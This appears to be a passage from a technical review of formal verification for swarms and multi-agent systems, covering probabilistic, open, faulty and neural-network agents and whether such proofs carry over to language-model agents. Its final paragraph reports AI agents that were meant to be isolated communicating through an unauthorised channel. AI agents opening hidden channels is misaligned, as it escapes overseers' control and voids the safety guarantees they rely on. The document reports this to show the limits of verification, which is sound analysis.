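| 10 × 10 | 31 | timed out | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | timed out |

The deadlines are the shortest times in which an ant could reach and mark the farthest cell. A move takes three steps and marking the last cell takes one more, so a cell two moves away takes 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 steps. With enough ants, each cell will have at least one ant that goes straight to it. The deadlines therefore don't show how well the algorithm works with few ants, or how evenly the ants revisit cells later, which matters for surveillance.

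The thresholds are also higher than necessary. On the 3 × 3 grid, an ant has eight equally likely routes before the deadline, and the method requires enough ants to cover all eight with probability 0.99, which is 51. But the grid is covered if each of the four cells next to the start is reached by some ant on its first move, and each of the four diagonal cells by some ant on its second. The chance that all n ants miss a given one of these eight cells on the relevant move is (3/4)ⁿ. With 24 ants, the chance of missing at least one of the eight is at most 8 × (3/4)²⁴, or about 0.8%, so 24 ants are enough.

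Listing every route also makes the calculation slow. On the 10 × 10 grid, the tool took 3.9 seconds to establish that coverage within 31 steps is emergent with probability 0.25, but it timed out before finding how many ants are needed.

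## Do the proofs extend to random, changing or learning agents, and to real collectives?

Most of the proofs so far assume that agents follow their template without error, that the same agents are present throughout, and that a person has written out all their rules. Since 2017, Kouvaros, Lomuscio, Pirovano and others have relaxed each of these assumptions. The resulting models are more realistic, but the procedures for checking them are usually more limited. For example, some are not guaranteed to reach an answer, and others can check behaviour only up to a time limit.

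### Agents that act at random

The 2018 method for emergence allowed random behaviour, but only for agents that all act at every tick and only for properties with a deadline. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) removed both restrictions. In its model, one action happens at a time. A scheduler picks which agent acts and which of its permitted actions it takes, and the result is random. The scheduler stands for whatever the designer can't predict, such as which robot is faster, and the method allows for the worst case. A typical property is "whatever the scheduler does, the probability that robot 1 ever leaves the arena is at most 10%".

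Their partial procedure adds probabilities to counter abstraction and computes the highest probability any scheduler can achieve in the abstract system. Every run of a real swarm has a counterpart there, so this number is an upper bound for all larger swarms. If the bound is 10% or less, the tool checks the few small swarms that the abstraction leaves out and returns "true" or "false". Otherwise it returns "FAIL", which leaves the question open.

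The main test was a foraging swarm. A resting robot leaves the nest with probability 0.5 each time it acts, and a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3. A robot that finds food then carries it home. Lomuscio and Pirovano conclude that, however many robots there are, the probability of bringing home two units of food within six steps is at most 50%. The abstract system had 277,593 states and took 48 seconds to build. When robots could search for one step longer, the tool exceeded its 150-second limit.

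This result limits how well the swarm can do but doesn't guarantee that it does well. Each step is one action by one robot, so six steps means six actions in total across the swarm. A hundred real robots working side by side would complete six actions almost at once, so we can't infer much from the bound about how fast a large swarm gathers food.

The bound is also very loose. Each unit of food takes at least three actions (leaving, finding and depositing), so two units take at least six. The chance that all six succeed first time is (0.5 × 0.3)², or about 2%. The abstract system probably gives a much higher figure because it doesn't count robots. Once one robot has food, the system can deposit food twice, as if a second robot had found some too. If we ignore travel, the probability of one find followed by two deposits is 33% within five actions and 49% within six. Both figures are consistent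 with the tool's results, which put the bound between 25% and 50%.

In other cases a high bound is correct. In the journal version, Lomuscio and Pirovano model robots that should stop between positions 19 and 21 on a track. Some have a sensor that can be wrong by up to two places, with all five readings equally likely. These robots stop when their sensor reads 20 or more, then signal the robots without sensors to stop too. At position 18, a sensor reads 20 with probability 0.2. With n sensors, the chance that at least one reads 20 and the swarm stops there is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one sensor and 79% for seven. The abstract system gives a bound of 100%, and the true figure approaches 100% as the swarm grows. An engineer who gets "FAIL" can't tell whether the swarm is unsafe, as here, or the abstraction is too coarse, as with the food.

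The journal version also wrongly treats "the event always has a probability above x" as equivalent to "the probability that the event doesn't happen is at most 1 − x". The second statement also allows a probability of exactly x, so the tool could certify "more than 50%" for an event with a probability of exactly 50%.

### Agents that come and go

*Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) covers systems that agents can join and leave while the system runs. A new agent begins in the template's starting state with a number that no other agent has had. It can leave at any moment but can't come back. Any number of agents may join, but each run has only finitely many.

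Kouvaros and colleagues reduce the case where agents join and leave to the problem of the earlier sections by adding two states to the template, one for agents that haven't joined yet and one for agents that have left. All the agents that will ever take part are then present from the start, though some are waiting to join. A run in which thirty agents come and go becomes a run of S(30) with the new template, so a proof for every n covers every pattern of arrivals and departures.

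The problem is still undecidable in general, but it is decidable for systems in which an agent reacts only to the set of actions performed and can't tell whether another agent is performing the same action as itself. For the interleaved models, the procedure is sound but incomplete. A cutoff for the original template carries over if new agents can't hold up the others, which Kouvaros and colleagues ensure by requiring a new agent to wait for a joint action that synchronises it with the rest.

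In the train example, two trains still can't be in the tunnel together. But a red light can stay red forever, because a train that leaves the system while inside the tunnel never turns it green. The tool needed only 45 states and a few thousandths of a second to find this.

In the model, the departed train no longer exists. A real train that loses radio contact in a tunnel is still there, so a light that stays red is the safe outcome. If a designer tried to fix the failure by resetting the light whenever contact is lost, the next train could hit the one still in the tunnel, and this model would not show the collision.

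### Agents that break down

A broken robot may stay in the swarm and keep moving and sending signals. To model this, Kouvaros and Lomuscio generate a template for faulty agents from the original one. A faulty agent can do everything a working one can, but its variables may also get stuck, flip or take a wrong value. The designer chooses which variables can fail and how. A start-up phase then assigns the two templates in a fixed proportion, such as one faulty robot for every three working ones. An ordinary parameterised check can then cover swarms of every size with that proportion.

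Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to the alpha algorithm. Faulty robots could head in the wrong direction, misjudge whether they were connected or fail to switch between modes. They checked whether every working robot knows it will be connected infinitely often. They report that this holds for swarms of any size if one robot in four is faulty, but fails if one in three is.

This is hard to reconcile with their 2015 result that essentially the same property is false for every swarm of three or more fault-free robots. A faulty robot is allowed to behave correctly throughout, so anything that holds on every path with faulty robots must also hold without faults. The two studies may have used different starting positions. In the 2017 paper, the robots start out connected and between them face every direction, which might rule out the earlier counterexample. But the paper doesn't mention the conflict,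 and until someone explains it, an engineer shouldn't rely on the figure of one in four.

Finding the limit this way means testing one proportion of faulty agents after another. *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) replaced these tests with a single calculation. The calculation labels states as ordinary model checking does, but each label also includes the smallest share of faulty agents that is enough to break the property from that state. The share at the initial state gives the limit for a swarm of a given size, and cutoff results extend it to other sizes.

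Two years later, Lomuscio and Pirovano's *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* gave faults probabilities. The designer states how likely each fault is in each situation, and every agent is equally likely to be faulty. This allows statements such as "the swarm recovers from a fault with probability above 90%", although the verification problem is again undecidable.

However, the model treats faults in different agents as independent, whereas identical robots often fail together, for example after a bad software update. The 2017 method avoids this weakness because it covers every combination of the listed faults up to the chosen proportion. Neither method covers kinds of fault that the designer didn't list.

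### Agents with neural networks

A finite template suits hand-written rules, but neural networks compute with real numbers. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had already allowed variables with infinitely many values in *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (2017). Predicate abstraction replaces each value with the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the speed above 30?". The resulting abstract system is finite, but if the questions are too coarse, it can fail a property that the real system satisfies.

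*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020), which Lomuscio wrote with Akintunde, Botoeva and others, studied a fixed number of agents that perceive through a neural network and act by conventional rules. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, working without Lomuscio, removed the restriction to a fixed number in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024). In their model, a network turns an agent's own state and the environment's state into a "percept", such as "willing to guard". Hand-written rules then determine which actions are allowed and what effects those actions have. Agents interact as in the synchronous models.

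Their method is sound and complete, but only for properties about what happens within a fixed number of steps. Without that limit, the problem is undecidable even for a known number of agents. To prove that something holds on every path after k steps, the method checks one abstract system and one small concrete system. To prove that something holds on at least one path, it looks for a size at which the swarm can match everything the abstract system does in k steps, and checks every size up to that one.

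Kouvaros and colleagues tested this on a game in which agents guard a colony. Each agent starts with 3 health points, can have at most 4, and dies at 0. An agent loses 2 points by guarding and gains 1 by resting, but if nobody guards, every agent loses 3. They asked whether two given agents can both be alive after k steps. Two agents can both survive two steps on their own, but for three to five steps the colony needs at least three members. Three agents can take turns, each losing 2 points on guard and regaining them over the next two steps. With only two agents, each has one step to recover between turns, and they can't both be alive after the third step.

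They also found that the agents aren't guaranteed to survive even one step, because everyone may choose to rest at the start and lose all 3 points. Training the network differently couldn't prevent this, since the rules let even a willing agent rest. So the test shows that the method works, but not whether the agents learned to cooperate.

The network was tiny, with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and two outputs, which makes 38 adjustable numbers if each neuron has the usual bias term. Even so, checking five steps with three agents took 133 seconds, and four steps with six agents took more than an hour. One check on the abstract system took 37 minutes, and several timed out.

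Memory is another limitation, because an agent that remembers can react differently to the same situation. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) gives a method for verifying several neural agents that have memory and interact with an uncertain environment. The method works only if a finite set of piecewise-linear constraints can describe the whole system. Such constraints can describe networks built from the common ReLU neuron, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

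### The gap between the model and the robots

Other researchers avoid cutoffs altogether. Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, start from a description of the bad states and search backwards. They use an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula about things such as numbers and lists can be true. A single formula, such as "at least two agents are in the restricted area", can describe infinitely many states, with any number of other agents.

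The train example shows how such a search can succeed. The search starts from the situation where two trains are in the tunnel. Just before that, one train must have been in the tunnel and another waiting, with the light green. Before that, the second train may have been away, with one train still in the tunnel and the light green. The only other way to reach either situation is for a train to leave the tunnel and turn the light green while another is still inside, but then two trains were already in the tunnel. The search finds no new situations and hasn't reached the initial state, where the tunnel is empty, so trains can't collide, however many there are.

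This approach works for both interleaved and synchronous models. But it checks only safety, meaning that no bad state can be reached, and not what agents know or whether something good eventually happens. Because the general problem is undecidable, the search can't finish for every system.

All of these methods prove properties of a model that a person wrote. The robots run a different program, and the proofs don't cover bugs in that program or physical effects that the model leaves out. Such details matter. A change in timing reversed Dixon and colleagues' result for two robots, and sensor interference helped to break up Nembrini and Winfield's real swarm.

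An engineer can narrow this gap, which better proofs can't close, by checking the same requirement in a formal model, in a detailed simulation and on a few real robots. If the results differ, at least one of them is wrong. A failing run from the model checker is especially useful because the engineer can try to reproduce it on the robots. A successful proof is harder to test this way, since no number of trials can confirm that something never happens.

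### Would the proofs apply to language-model agents?

The systems in these papers are mostly robots, trains and simple games. Applying the same proofs to a large group of language-model agents would require a finite template, a small number of kinds of agent, and a complete account of how the agents can affect each other.

Language-model agents come closest to meeting the requirement that agents come in only a few kinds. An operator may run thousands of copies of one model, which are identical in the way that robots with the same program are. If the copies have different instructions or tools, the operator can treat each combination as a separate role, as long as there aren't many combinations. But identical copies also share weaknesses. A message that misleads one may well mislead most of the others, so it would be unsafe to assume that they fail independently.

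A finite template exists only in principle. A language model that has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) and takes in up to 100,000 tokens at a time has about 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of full length. Counter abstraction works with *sets* of local states, and it was already hard to apply to foraging robots. A designer could replace the agent with a small model that has states such as "idle", "working" and "waiting for approval". But the proof would hold for the real agents only if they behave as the small model does, and none of the methods above can establish this for a network with billions of parameters.

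The hardest requirement to meet is describing how the agents interact. Agents in the synchronous models can't identify or count each other, but language-model agents can read each other's messages, see who sent them and count votes. They may also start new agents and give them instructions, whereas every new agent in the open systems modelled in 2019 starts in the same state.

Even a very detailed model covers only the channels its designer knows about. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel. A proof that assumed they were isolated could have been free of errors and still not have applied to how those agents would actually behave.
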